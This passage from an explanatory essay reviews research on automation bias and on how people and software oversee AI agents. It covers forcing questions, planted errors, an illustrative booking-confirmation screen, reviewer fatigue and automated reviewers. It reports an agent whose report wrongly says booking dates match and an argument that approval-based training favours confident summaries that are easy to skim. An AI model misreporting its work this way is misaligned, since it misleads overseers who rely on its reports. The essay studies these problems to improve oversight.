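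Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and had everyone classify more samples alone. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made the AI's characteristic error 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. The researchers conclude that the warning gave some protection against learning the AI's bias, but the gap between the warned and unwarned groups in that experiment could be due to chance.

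More thorough instruction may work better than a reminder. Kupfer and colleagues report that in Skitka's experiment with two-person crews, participants who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the aid outperformed those who were only prompted to verify it.

### Answering before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared three designs of this kind, known as "cognitive forcing functions". Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

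The analysis covered 199 people. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and others had no AI. The forcing designs required people to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
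| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a click may help as much as a 30-second wait.

Across all the meals, though, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). With the designs, they presumably followed a little less of the AI's good advice, which offset their gains when the AI was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one, as when booking a non-refundable ticket.

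Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who most liked and trusted a system tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by asking customers which they prefer may pick one that leaves them less likely to catch errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, reports no positive effect from common kinds of explanation or displays of the AI's uncertainty, but lists cognitive forcing among the measures that had one. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which forcing did not help 373 people judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

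The test closest to a guided task is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Its 214 participants worked on writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which a language model produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

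Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, and they did not make the work more mentally demanding. Adding "what if" questions to them seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Users nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another sign that their preferences are a poor guide to what works.

Asking the employee about assumptions suits the Edinburgh booking, because the whole trip depends on an assumption about the month. The employee would still have to know or find out that the assumption was false. Asking them to type the dates from memory would be riskier, because someone who half remembers the first message may type "February", see that it matches the booking and feel surer than before.

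### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, many airports use software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software then tells the screener whether they caught it, and managers use the results to estimate the catch rate.

In a 2007 laboratory experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage for targets. Short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback helped them keep looking carefully through longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. The searchers had no automated advice, so the experiment tested the effect of rare targets rather than automation bias.

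Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in decision aids and pointing out the ones people miss, but they did not test this. Experiments in which people saw an aid fail during training suggest that planting errors could help, but mainly with the kind of error people have seen. An employer would therefore need to plant several kinds.

Planted errors suit people who review many items. Someone who approves 100 bookings a day could check two false ones without much trouble, as long as the system cancels them before any money is spent, but a person who books two trips a month would see too few to stay in practice. A handful of planted errors is also a poor measure of skill, since a reviewer who catches only half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching the first three.

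### A last screen that shows the early choices

In the flight, recruitment, tissue and meal tasks, one wrong recommendation did not affect the next. None of these experiments tested how accountability, warnings or planted errors affect the final confirmation of a guided task. Researchers studying agents have mainly tested displays of the agent's work and extra confirmation points. The clearest gain was in Hossain and colleagues' study, where participants approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's instructions and the agent's earlier actions.

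That result suggests putting the early choices and the evidence for them on the last screen. The version of the Edinburgh screen below illustrates this, but its details are invented and the design has not been tested.

| What the agent chose | What it based this on | Can you undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting on 9–11 February** | Organisers' message of 11 January. **There is a newer message from the organisers, dated 18 January, which the agent did not use.** [Open both] | Every booking below depends on this |
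| Return train, £160 | Earliest arrival within the spending limit | No refund |
| Hotel, two nights, £240 | Nearest to the venue | Free cancellation until 7 February |
| **Button: "Buy train tickets for 9–11 February, no refund"** | | |

The date comes first because every booking depends on it. The employee can see from the refund terms that a mistake about the train would cost £160 but that they could still cancel the hotel, so they can judge how much checking is worthwhile. The button shows the date and the consequence instead of just the price.

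The line about the newer message helps the person most in catching the error, and it should not come from the agent's account of its work. An agent that has read only the older message will report that the dates match. An ordinary search for later messages from the same sender would find the March one without any understanding of the trip. In the tests of displays for browser agents, ticks based on the agent's claims seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers.

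Even this screen relies on the employee opening the message and taking in its contents. Some of Manzey's students failed to take in a reading they had just opened. The screen also takes longer to read. A trip involves dozens of small choices, and listing them all would make the date hard to notice again, so the designer would have to include only the choices that later steps depend on. A fair test would give people correct bookings as well as wrong ones, since a line about a newer message could also lead them to cancel correct bookings.

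### Looking after the people who check

A better screen does not help a reviewer who is exhausted or no longer knows the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and propose measures for both agent developers and the organisations that use agents.

Some of their proposals for developers resemble the remedies above. People would record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before an important step. The agent would finish a logical unit of work before presenting it, so the reviewer could judge related actions together. Software would first check anything that does not need human judgement.

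Organisations could help reviewers catch errors by arranging breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Reviewers could regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that someone still knows how to do it. Managers could avoid assigning reviewers work that they benefit from approving, and drop targets that reward volume. An employer could also plant errors in the work and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that measures like breaks and rotation keep working even when the reviewer's judgement has begun to slip.

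Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If someone spends less and less time on each review but approves just as much, or takes no longer over complicated actions than simple ones, they may have stopped paying attention, or they may have become faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance evaluations, and that people may learn to meet the measure without checking more carefully. For example, an employee who knows that the company times reviews could leave the screen open while doing something else.

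The paper also extends this concern to how companies train AI systems. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review less likely. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper only argues for it and does not demonstrate it in a working agent.

The proposals come from several fields, and nobody has tested them together on people supervising agents. The time and money they require also vary widely. A bank that relies on agents to prepare its accounts has good reason to keep accountants who can prepare them by hand. But making an employee book every fifth trip without the agent would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save, to preserve a skill the employee may hardly need.

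### Leaving routine checks to software

The alternative is to stop asking people to do routine checks. An automated reviewer can read every line of an agent's log without getting bored, and in Anthropic's trial it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. On this view, breaks and better screens are expensive and only slightly improve people's checking, which software already does better.

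Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend automated checks and mention "guardian agents" that could watch for signs that a reviewer is tiring. They reject the stronger claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that different users can want conflicting things from the same system, and that users' approval is an unreliable measure of whether the system did the right thing. Current safety rules also require human oversight.

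An automated reviewer needs a source of information other than the agent's log, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed Loran-C. If it reads only the log, it will find the February message and a booking for February, and approve the booking. It will probably find that the meeting is in March if it searches the inbox afresh for the date.

A separate search would check the month of a booking better than a tired employee could, but it could not tell whether the employee would rather pay £60 more than leave home at five in the morning. This suggests using software to compare bookings with their sources, and asking people about their preferences and about losses they cannot reverse. This division has the drawback Bainbridge described, because an employee who never has to check dates will be poorly prepared to catch a wrong one when the software misses it.

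Whether to keep a human check alongside the automated one depends on how many errors people catch that the software misses. In Anthropic's trial, people caught very few such errors. If that is typical, a company would gain more from improving the automated check than from asking people to read the same commands again.
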